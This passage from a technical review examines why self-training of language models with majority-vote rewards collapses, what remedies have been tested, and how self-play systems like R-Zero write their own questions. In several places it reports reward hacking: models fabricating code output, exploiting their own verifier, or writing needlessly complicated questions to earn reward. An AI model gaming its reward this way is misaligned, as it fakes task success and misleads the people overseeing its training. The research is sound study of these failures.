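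Longer training runs support the distinction. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic for 500 steps with deliberately faulty rewards. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A reward that also accepted any response containing the word "python" led the model to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model added it to solutions that were mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off early but did not collapse.

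In another of their tests, the reward accepted answers close to the right one. Accepting near misses only above or only below the right answer was worse than accepting them on both sides, although it made fewer errors. One-sided errors push the answers to every question in the same direction, either too high or too low.

Training can still fail when the average direction is unchanged. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by only about four points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Errors specific to each question also do harm. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Their labels stayed fixed for three passes through the data, so the same errors recurred, whereas majority voting recomputes the labels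 on each pass.

Fresh votes also deliver more of the gold update than old votes of similar accuracy. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses with the original model's majority answers. These were right almost as often as the current votes (33% compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current votes.

### From single updates to a training run

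The batch-level account predicts that training on some questions can correct the majority answer to others. Wilson and colleagues tested this on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were almost entirely absent from the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps with the majority reward, the majority answer became right on 13 of those 66 and wrong on 3 of the other 68.

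Some corrections would occur by chance. When the team split the trained model's samples into two halves, four of the 55 problems with a wrong majority in one half had a correct majority in the other. The observed rate of correction was nearly three times this chance rate, but the ratio is rough because the chance rate is based on only four problems.

Gold labels still did better than the majority reward. Across all 500 problems, maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with the majority reward and to 0.845 with gold labels. Single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 points with the majority reward and 26.2 points with gold labels. The majority reward produced about 90% of the gold run's improvement in single-response accuracy but only about a quarter of its improvement in maj@64.

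Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, although a larger batch should help if misdirection within each step were the cause. The gap may instead come from small errors that build up over many steps. The errors at steps 3 to 11 had an average cosine of 0.03 between steps, compared with 0.40 for the gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.59. A random walk would have given an exponent of 0.54 on the same data, so the errors tended slightly to repeat.

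Errors with an average cosine of 0.03 would begin to build up in a common direction after roughly 33 steps, according to the formula for adding vectors. This run lasted only 26 steps, but the runs that collapse do so after hundreds. If nothing else changed, though, the accumulated error would level off at around a tenth of the accumulated gold signal, so the errors would have to become more alike during training to cause a collapse.

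### Where each account holds

The per-question theory, which caps accuracy at the original majority-vote level, fits best when a model trains on a single problem, where it held in 22 of 25 runs. It also fits much of the 20-step run. Single-response accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 18.5% to 37.4%, still below the original majority-vote accuracy of 50.3%, so most of that gain did not require any majority votes to change.

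It cannot explain the 13 corrected majorities or a TTRL result that Wilson and colleagues cite, in which maj@64 on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. TTRL trained on those same 500 problems, so training on some questions affects the answers to others even when a fixed set is repeated. The batch-level account explains these results better, and it should hold best for large batches of varied, new questions early in training.

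Wilson and colleagues expect more trouble when a run repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. But He and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on 32 problems with wrong labels, and it did not collapse. This may be because the majority reward has no further effect once all the responses to a question agree, which limits how much error each question can contribute.

Haoyu Wang and colleagues distinguish two sources of wrong votes, which should also behave differently over time. When the model's most common answer is right but loses a vote by chance, the error will often disappear the next time the question comes up. When its most common answer is wrong, the same error returns. A misconception that affects many questions is worse, because the resulting errors push the model in the same direction within a single batch.

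Under the batch-level account, training is therefore stable only while the errors stay incoherent, or at least much less coherent than the correct signal. A model that starts giving the same answer to every problem breaks this condition completely, because every wrong vote then reinforces the same habit. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the different final answers in each batch during training with the majority reward. As accuracy collapsed, the number fell rapidly until whole batches shared one answer.

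That pattern fits the condition but does not show whether the errors became coherent before accuracy fell or only as a result. Wilson and colleagues' measurements don't settle this because they did not analyse the stage after step 15 of their majority-vote run, when the entropy of the model's outputs rose sharply. Testing the condition would require measuring the errors' alignment throughout a run that collapses, using gold labels only for the measurement.

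## Experiments on preventing or delaying collapse

Training with the majority reward collapses when the wrong votes on many questions come to favour the same answer. Developers can stop training before that happens, take the labels from something other than the current model, or check the answers with a tool. Most tests of these remedies ran for a few hundred to about a thousand updates, so a remedy that kept training stable for longer than plain majority voting may still fail later.

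### Early stopping and KL penalties

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with the majority reward, holding out 1% of the problems, about 174, with their gold labels. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same update as accuracy on three other test sets, so stopping there gave a model close to its best on all of them. Early stopping keeps the gain but rules out further improvement, and this peak was well below what gold-label training eventually reached.

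A penalty for moving away from the original model requires no labels, but weak penalties have done little to prevent collapse. Shafayat's run collapsed despite a penalty with $\beta = 0.001$. He's team tried a stronger penalty, which delayed collapse only briefly. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from giving the same answer to every question would also limit how much training could raise the probability of correct answers.

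### Small training sets

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority reward on random subsets of DAPO. Every run had 600 updates, with 32 problems per update. Training stayed stable on subsets of 32 or 128 problems. On subsets of 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems, the reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the runs on 32 problems collapsed and all of the runs on 512 did.

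The run with 32 problems stayed stable through 600 passes over its data, while the run with 16,384 problems collapsed in little more than one pass, so repetition did not cause the collapse.

He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour, while training on many problems forces a general change. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But they measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, so it is weak evidence about behaviour on other problems, and the collapse itself may have caused some of the difference.

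Shafayat and colleagues propose a simpler explanation. On a small set of questions, the model's responses to each question soon agree, and the majority reward then has no further effect. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses disagree, so the reward keeps pushing the model toward consistency until it gives the same answer to every question. This fits the collapse that He's team saw when training on a fixed set of old responses, because the updates never stopped when the responses couldn't change.

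Collapse can still happen with a small set of questions. Two of the collapses that Haoyu Wang's team saw were on the 30 questions of AIME 2025.

### What test-time training gains

A method that works on small sets can be used to train on the test questions themselves. He et al. compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on the DAPO dataset, using 40 problems per update for both. In the AMC run, performance on both AMC and AIME 2024 improved and then levelled off, while in the DAPO run it rose and then fell as usual.

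The table shows what this adds to voting without training. It compares two sets of accuracy results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026).

| | AIME 2024 (30 questions) | AMC (83 questions) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one response | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| Original model, vote over 16 responses | 19.2 | 49.4 | 65.0 |
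| After TTRL on that test set, one response | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |

On the two smaller sets, training did no better than voting, although the trained model needs only one response per question. On MATH-500, training scored eight points higher. Shafayat and colleagues also found larger gains over voting on larger test sets, as one would expect if training on some questions corrects the answers to others.

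The AMC result casts doubt on an earlier comparison. He et al. reported that this model scored 48.9% on AIME 2024 after TTRL, well above the original model's voting score. That figure is the same as the AMC score here, so they may have mislabelled the test set. If so, the figure should be compared with the AMC voting score that Liao et al. measured, and TTRL shows no advantage over that score.

Some of the gains carry over to other questions. Training on the 30 AIME problems alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 65.5%, though better formatting may account for much of this. The method is of limited use for continued improvement because the updates stop once the responses agree.

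### Labels from a fixed or slowly changing model

When Shafayat and colleagues used stored votes from the original model as training labels, the run avoided collapse and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes. They conclude that updating the labels may bring little benefit and can cause instability.

The gradient measurements from October 2026 seem to favour fresh votes, since the original model's votes produced less of the gold update than current votes of similar accuracy. The two findings are compatible if the fixed labels mainly make the update smaller. Wilson and colleagues point out that an adaptive optimizer largely compensates for a constant shrinkage because it rescales its own steps. Shafayat's team used an adaptive optimizer, AdamW.

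Another drawback of fixed labels is that they never improve. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a compromise in which a second copy of the model, the teacher, supplies the votes. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the trained model's parameters. Each update mixes in about 1% of the current model at first and almost nothing by the end. After 300 updates on this schedule, the original parameters still make up just over a fifth of the average.

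They also tried a remedy in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reworded each question, and the majority answer to one version became the label for the other. The table shows the results of training Qwen3-8B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Current model | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Current model, reworded question | 78.4 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
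| Frozen teacher | 78.0 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Slowly updated teacher, reworded question | 81.6 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| Gold labels | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

Plain majority voting collapsed during these runs, which lasted about 300 updates. Its scores in the table are far from zero, so they presumably come from a checkpoint before the collapse. If so, the slowly updated teacher's lead of two to five points is roughly the gain from stable training over early stopping. Using gold labels added another six to eight points.

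The frozen teacher's labels hardly improved in accuracy during training, while the updated teacher's labels improved steadily. Because the schedule nearly freezes the updated teacher by the end, these runs do not show whether a teacher that kept following the model would eventually collapse with it.

Rewording prevented collapse when the models trained on MATH, but not when they trained on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suspect that MATH questions are easier to reword in varied ways. Even with rewording, a model can earn the full reward by answering 1 to every question, because it will also answer 1 to the reworded version.

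### Easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO (about 5,800 problems). They selected these problems either by the original model's accuracy, which requires gold labels, or by the share of its sampled answers that matched the majority answer, which does not. Neither version collapsed in three passes (roughly 1,090 updates), whereas performance had peaked after 400 to 600 updates when training on the full set. Accuracy also reached about the same level as training with gold labels on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable when trained on the same problems.

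This agrees with the earlier example, in which a stock answer won its first votes on hard questions. But the reward also rose quickly to about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues warn that collapse could still occur with more training.

### Voting with a tool

The remedies so far still rely on a model's votes. Liao and colleagues have a small coding model write a Python program that redoes the calculation in each response. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the response counts as five votes instead of one.

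This could correct the weaker model's vote on the coat problem, where the wrong answer, 40, beat the right one, 39.60, by five votes to three. If two of the right responses and one of the wrong ones pass the check, 39.60 wins by 11 votes to 9.

The method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three test sets. Average gains per model ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points. The largest single gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, an increase of about one and a half questions.

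The check was unreliable. On AIME, it passed only 41% to 59% of the correct responses, depending on the model, and fewer than 40% of the responses it passed were correct. Liao and colleagues found that giving extra votes to responses that passed worked better than discarding those that failed. They also found that labels were less stable with a very weak coding model than with plain voting.

Some of the benefit may come from the second model's knowledge. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote its own checking programs, it reached only 16.7% on AIME. But two other models kept most of their gains when they wrote their own programs, which supports the claim that checking itself helps.

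Tool-verified voting did even better on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6% with plain voting but rose to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the responses. These results show that checking responses can improve the labels, but not that it prevents collapse in long runs. In the mathematics experiments, the models trained on the test questions for 10 to 80 passes, and plain voting is usually stable in that setting.

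### Self-verification on Countdown

He et al. had the model judge its own answers on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, one solution for 3, 7 and 25 with a target of 46 is 25 + 3 × 7. Checking an expression is easier than finding one because it takes a single calculation instead of a search.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Self-verification gave higher accuracy than the trajectory-level entropy reward for both models. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. They attribute the drop to the model exploiting its own verifier. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two verification prompts, whereas the instruction-tuned version learned with both,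 rising from above 60% to above 80%.

It is unclear whether this experiment trained the model without an answer key. The paper says that the model's own verdict supplies the reward, but also that "for reward score computation, we use the ground truth scoring function". The second statement may refer only to measurement, since the paper plots the self-verification reward separately and reports that it was often wrong. The training code would show which reward was used.

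He and colleagues group this method with external rewards. But if the model's verdict was the reward, the reward was self-generated, on a task where checking is easy. The recovery in reward accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a verifier that approved everything would become more accurate as the share of correct solutions rose.

### Collapse when the reward comes from running code

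Even an external check may not keep training stable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming problems and rewarded them only when their code passed the tests. In one run, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 updates, then fell to nearly zero by update 200.

Unlike in reward collapse, the reward fell along with accuracy, which points to unstable optimization rather than a reward that favours wrong answers.

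Lin then ran chains of ten training campaigns, each with up to 20 updates and each starting from a checkpoint of the last, to compare three levels of intervention:

- **Between campaigns.** A program called CARE compares the final score with the peak, then decides which checkpoint to keep and how long to train next.
- **Within a campaign.** Early stopping carries the best checkpoint forward and ends the next campaign three updates after the step at which the last one peaked.
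- **In the update rule.** GRPO replaces REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method.

The table shows pass@1 at the end of the chain, averaged over three to five runs.

| | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| GRPO | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7 | 20.4 |
| GRPO with early stopping | not reported | 17.0 |

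CARE helped the smaller model most, while early stopping and GRPO helped the larger one more. Combining the two improved two of three runs by about three points, but the third fell to zero in its last campaign. None of the averages for the 7B model exceeded the untrained model's 25.0%, so the interventions limited the decline but produced no lasting gain.

KL penalties did not help here either. In three consecutive campaigns of 50 updates, pass@1 always peaked at 94% or more. It ended at 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with $\beta = 0.05$. Lin suggests that the penalty held the model close to the damaged checkpoint that each campaign started from.

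The size of the collapse in the short campaigns is uncertain. Lin reports that pass@1 ended about 17 points below its peak with both REINFORCE and GRPO, but the highest of 20 noisy measurements will exceed the last even if the model never changes. Random variation with a standard deviation of nine points would produce a gap that large.

After five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, the 7B model also scored much higher on a separate test (41.5%) than on the test at the end of training (12.3%). The two tests used different problems, but a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, because an untrained 32B model scored similarly on both (34.2% and 37.7%).

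### Delaying collapse or removing its cause

KL penalties, rewording and easier questions can only delay reward collapse, because the current model still supplies its own labels and would earn the maximum reward by giving one answer to every question. Early stopping avoids the collapse by ending the run, and a small training set nearly ends training once the responses agree.

Fixing the labels stops the trained model from influencing them, which removes one cause of collapse, but it also preserves the original model's mistakes. Updating the teacher slowly lets some of those labels improve but gives the model some influence over them again.

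Only an external check removes the reward for agreement itself, and the check must be accurate enough that its errors don't favour the same kind of response on every question. Tool-verified voting removes that reward only in part, because unchecked responses still count as votes. A stronger test would train on all of DAPO for well over 1,000 updates, past the point where plain voting has collapsed. Lin's results suggest also including a run with gold labels, to separate failures of the reward from failures of the optimization.

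## Experiments with harder problems and self-written questions

When a model trains on a fixed set of questions, the majority reward has no further effect once the model's answers to each question agree. New, slightly harder questions would keep the training going, but the model would have to label questions it is worse at answering, and any mistakes would go into the next round's training data.

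Arithmetic and mazes allow a clean test because a program can calculate the correct answer to a problem of any size. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Nayoung Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues mostly used transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) with only 14 million parameters. They trained these models from scratch on one task at a time, so the models had no other text to learn from.

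### One more digit per round

In one experiment, the models added numbers written with the last digit first. Training began with 2 million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits. Each round then had three steps:

1. A program writes 50,000 sums that are one digit longer than before.
2. The model answers each sum once, by greedy decoding, and its answers become the labels.
3. The model trains on the original sums and all the self-labelled ones, with the newest set making up half of what it sees.

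This works only if a model trained on 16-digit sums can already do most 17-digit ones. On harder tasks, the team also filtered the labels by length or by a vote among several models.

| Task | Correctly labelled at the start | Filter | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | up to 16 digits | none | 100 digits |
| Copying a string of digits | up to 10 digits | none | over 120 digits |
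| Ordinary addition | up to 10 digits | length | 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | up to 5 × 5 digits | length and vote | 9 × 9 digits |
| Finding a path through a maze | up to 9 moves | vote | about 30 moves |

Accuracy on the four arithmetic and copying tasks was still close to perfect at these sizes, so the models had learned to solve problems far larger than those in their correctly labelled data. This doesn't contradict the information argument, since the 16-digit sums already demonstrate the rule for adding, and a program supplied the new problems in order of difficulty.

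The models also did well on unusually hard sums. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so the team wrote some that did. After ten rounds of self-labelling, with sums of up to 19 digits, accuracy on sums with 20 consecutive carries was almost perfect for reversed addition and 80% for ordinary addition.

The last three tasks in the table failed without a filter. Ordinary addition got worse after a few rounds, and accuracy on 6 × 6-digit multiplication was 13.7% after seven rounds. Neither filter checks answers against the correct ones. Wrong answers were often too short because the models left out digits or steps, so the length filter discards answers much shorter than the longest in the batch.

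### How label errors compound

Nayoung Lee and colleagues call the typical failure an error avalanche. A model trained on partly wrong labels does worse on the next length, so its next labels contain more errors. If accuracy fell by just 1% of its value with each extra digit, it would drop to 43% of its starting value between 16 and 100 digits. The successful runs must have kept errors from accumulating like this.

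The team tested how many errors a model could tolerate by adding wrong labels at round 5 or round 20 of reversed addition, then continuing training for five more rounds. Accuracy remained stable up to a certain error rate and crashed above it. The models tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5.

An invented formula shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose the error rate in the next round is

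$$e_{t+1} = 0.005 + 10\,e_t^2$$

The first term represents new mistakes on longer problems. The squared term reflects the assumption that a few scattered errors have little effect on a model, but that it learns from frequent ones. The table shows how the error rate, in percent, changes from two starting values.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 8.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
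| Above the threshold | 11.0 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 75.1 |

The threshold here is about 9.5%. A filter can let some errors through as long as it keeps the error rate below that threshold in every round.

The kind of error also matters. In a separate test, the team replaced labels on 19-digit sums with random numbers of the same length, and the model still performed well when 80% of the labels were random. The model's own errors did more harm than random ones at the same label accuracy. This fits the gradient measurements by Wilson's team, in which errors did the most damage when they pushed many answers the same way, as a habit of dropping digits would.

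The models' accuracy on sums they had labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds. They could still learn to add longer numbers, apparently by treating the wrong labels as exceptions.

### Why voting among separate models helped

For multiplication, Nayoung Lee's team trained five models with different random seeds and kept a label only if at least four models agreed on it. When multiplying a 5-digit number by a 6-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the labels they kept were right. Separately trained models tend to make different mistakes, so four of them rarely reach the same wrong answer.

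The vote is accurate, but it discards many problems. If each model were right on 31% of problems, independently of the others, at least four would be right on the same problem only about 3.5% of the time. The real figure could be quite different because some models were much better than others.

The team also had a single model label five times as many problems, without a vote. It did worse than a single model that labeled the usual number, presumably because the extra labels repeated its errors. In another variant, all five models trained on one shared set of labels. They did worse on longer problems than five models that each trained on their own labels, which suggests that the models need to stay different for the vote to work well.

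Each model in these comparisons gave one greedy answer per problem, so the comparisons don't test the usual majority vote over several answers sampled from one model. But they suggest a weakness in that vote, because answers sampled from one model can share a misconception that a separately trained model might not have.

On mazes, a vote among three models worked about as well as a program that checked every move and the end point. Voting can evidently come close to an external check when the models' mistakes differ enough.

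### R-Zero: a model that writes its own questions

A program can easily write longer sums, but there is no comparable way to make a geometry or probability question slightly harder. The alternative is to have a language model write the questions. Jiaxin Huang's team tried this with a filter that kept questions when the model's answers agreed, which probably favoured easy questions.

Chengsong Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, instead look for questions that divide the model's answers. They start with two copies of the same base model, a question writer and a solver, and train them in turn:

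1. The writer produces questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The writer earns the most when half of the answers match the majority answer.
2. The trained writer produces 8,000 new questions. A program keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the majority, and uses the majority answer as the label.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 updates, with a reward for matching the label.

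If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the majority, the writer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac12\right|$$

The writer's reward is 1 when five of the ten answers match, 0.6 when three or seven do, and 0 when all ten do. The writer also loses some of its reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Without this penalty, the solver's average math score was about three points lower.

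The table shows the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

All three models improved and then lost part of the gain, and the largest model peaked last. The 4B model made 84% of its total gain in the first round. Questions from an untrained question writer raised the 4B model's score to 45.0, so some of the improvement didn't require training the writer.

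### Why harder questions get worse labels

The solver labels each round's questions before training on them. To check these labels, Chengsong Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 4B model.

| | Round 1 questions | Round 2 questions | Round 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 79 | 69 | 63 |
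| Solver before training on them | 48 | 53 | 45 |
| Solver after training on them | 59 | 51.5 | 50.5 |

The questions did become harder. The solver from the end of round 1 answered 59% of the first set correctly, 53% of the second and 47% of the third. The advantage of voting over a single answer fell from 31 points in the first round to 16 in the second and 18 in the third, so the solver had less to learn from its own votes. GPT-4o may have made more mistakes on harder questions, in which case the labels were somewhat better than these figures suggest.

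The reward helps explain the decline because it depends on how many of the solver's answers agree, not on whether they are right. The writer gets the same reward for a question whether half the answers are correct or half share the same mistake. As the solver improves, its answers to easier questions all agree, and those questions no longer earn a reward. The writer then has to produce harder questions, and the solver's most common answer to these is more likely to be wrong.

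The filter makes this worse because it discards questions on which eight or more answers agree, and these tend to have the most reliable labels. It still helps overall, because it also removes ambiguous questions on which hardly any answers agree. Without the filter, the 4B model's average fell by about two points on mathematics and more than four on general reasoning.

An even split can also arise in different ways. If five answers out of ten are 12 and the other five are all different from one another, 12 has a clear lead. If the other five are all 15, the vote is a tie and the label is little better than a coin toss. The writer earns the full reward in both cases, and could also earn it with a question that has two reasonable readings and no single right answer.

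*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several variants of the solver, takes the majority answer of each, and gives the question writer an extra reward when those answers differ. It labels each question with the majority answer across all the variants' responses. Like the vote among separate multiplication models, comparing variants could expose a mistake that only one of them makes. But the extra reward also favours questions on which the combined vote is least certain.

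### Checking questions and answers by running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids voting by using programming tasks, which one model both writes and solves. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model must infer one of the three from the other two. Running the program shows whether an answer is right, so labels do not become less reliable as the tasks get harder.

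R-Zero nevertheless did slightly better in mathematics when Chengsong Huang's team compared the two. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6% to 52.7% with Absolute Zero and to 53.7% with R-Zero. But this is weak evidence about the value of checking, because R-Zero trained on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on code.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the checks within a single system. One model wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. In some training runs, a program entered the training set only if two executions succeeded and gave the same output. Separately, they rewarded predictions either for matching the true output or for agreeing with the model's other answers. They repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language whose programs always give one definite number. The table shows final accuracy in percent for training runs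 in which the reward for writing programs was based on true outputs.

| | Starting model | Questions checked | Questions not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, reward for true output | 14 | 71 | 0.2 |
| Python, reward for agreement | 14 | 67 | 0.2 |
| Simple language, reward for true output | 53 | 61 | 50 |
| Simple language, reward for agreement | 53 | 63 | 38 |

When questions were checked, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding true output. Without the check, even rewarding true output failed in Python, because the training set filled with programs whose output could vary between runs. The simple language doesn't allow such programs. There, accuracy stayed near its starting level when true output was rewarded, but rewarding agreement still caused a collapse.

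Pu and colleagues conclude that selecting sound questions matters more for stability than the choice of reward. That may not hold for other tasks or longer runs. Shafayat's team found that training with the majority-vote reward collapsed after several hundred updates on the DAPO problems, even though those problems all had definite answers.

The team also tried admitting some of the failed programs. Admitting 5% of them widened the gap between agreement and accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions collapsed only when they admitted 40%. A loop can therefore reward many wrong answers well before its test scores show a problem.

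### What happens over more rounds

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Chenxu Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, the longest published run of the method. Accuracy peaked at round 4, stayed roughly level for a while and began a clear decline at round 9. Neither the variety of the model's text nor the entropy of its outputs was a useful warning sign.

They propose a different warning sign. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. If it does no worse, the next round adds little new material. In the R-Zero run, this measure reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The measure needs no gold labels, but it detects only novelty, so a round full of new mistakes could also score well.

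Other systems have kept improving for somewhat longer. *R-Diverse* (2026), which aims for more varied questions, reports gains over five rounds, whereas its R-Zero baseline typically levelled off or declined after three. *Tool-R0* (2026), in which a model writes its own tasks to practise using software tools, also ran for five rounds. Smaller models peaked at around the third, while a larger one was still improving at the end. Five rounds are too few to tell whether these changes prevent a decline or only postpone it, because in the longer run of R-Zero a clear decline took nine rounds to appear.

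A stronger check makes much longer runs possible. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trains a model to write and prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. This check keeps wrong proofs from entering the training data as correct ones. Earlier systems of this kind still stopped improving in long runs because, according to the paper, the question writer learned to earn rewards with artificially complicated statements from which the solver learned nothing useful.

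Its remedy is to have the same model also rate each new statement for clarity and for relevance to a set of unsolved target problems. With this addition, the system took fewer than 80 rounds to surpass the best final result of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than a model with 671 billion did with four attempts per problem. The smaller model had practised toward specific targets, so this result doesn't show that it is better at mathematics in general. But the target problems gave the system a basis for choosing one hard question over another, which neither a majority vote nor a proof checker provides.

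## Controlled audits of what self-training adds and destroys

Training loops often raise average accuracy, at least for a while, but the average can rise without the model solving any new problems. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts per problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it solves six of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen to 54%, while its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%.

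Researchers therefore look for new ability by comparing models at large $k$ or by following individual problems before and after training. Both methods need a control, because a model tested twice can solve different problems each time, even without training in between.

### Original models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared original models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with an external check, at large $k$, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the original 32B model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose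 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could explain why the original models did so well, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

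Less varied sampling explained only part of the narrowing. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs matched the original's entropy improved its pass@k slightly, but it still scored below the original. However, a model trained on reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat the model it started from at every $k$.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning but right afterward. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Most of the improvement from short training came from better formatting, though longer training brought a modest gain in reasoning.

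Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs new methods on the problems where it samples no correct solution. It would have to learn those methods by training on other problems.

### Did prolonged training solve new problems?

The main opposing evidence is ProRL (2025), a much longer reinforcement learning run on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, summarizes ProRL's claims that pass@k rose at every $k$ and that the trained model solved some problems that the original always failed.

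In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the released ProRL models with the original model question by question. Four of them also co-wrote the ProRL paper. They gave the original and trained models the same number of attempts at each question, up to 8,192, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original did not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

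If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced roughly as many gains as losses, so chance cannot explain an imbalance of 175 to 48. Some of the 48 could still be lucky samples.

ProRL's strongest cases were certain puzzles. On one type of graph-colouring problem, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the original model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another, it succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the original, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the original scored 40%.

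Wu and colleagues also found that the original model often gave puzzle answers in a format the checking program rejected, such as a fraction in LaTeX. They clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, which ProRL's own evaluation had not done. Some of the new ability ProRL reported may therefore have been better formatting, though the trained model still led on the first graph-colouring problem after this correction.

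Training does not always cause these losses. Wu's team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per question on Minerva, the original model solved 63% of questions, the fine-tuned version 67% and the reinforcement learning version 55%. With one attempt, the reinforcement learning version did better than the fine-tuned one, solving 41% compared with 36%.

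### Self-training with a perfect checker

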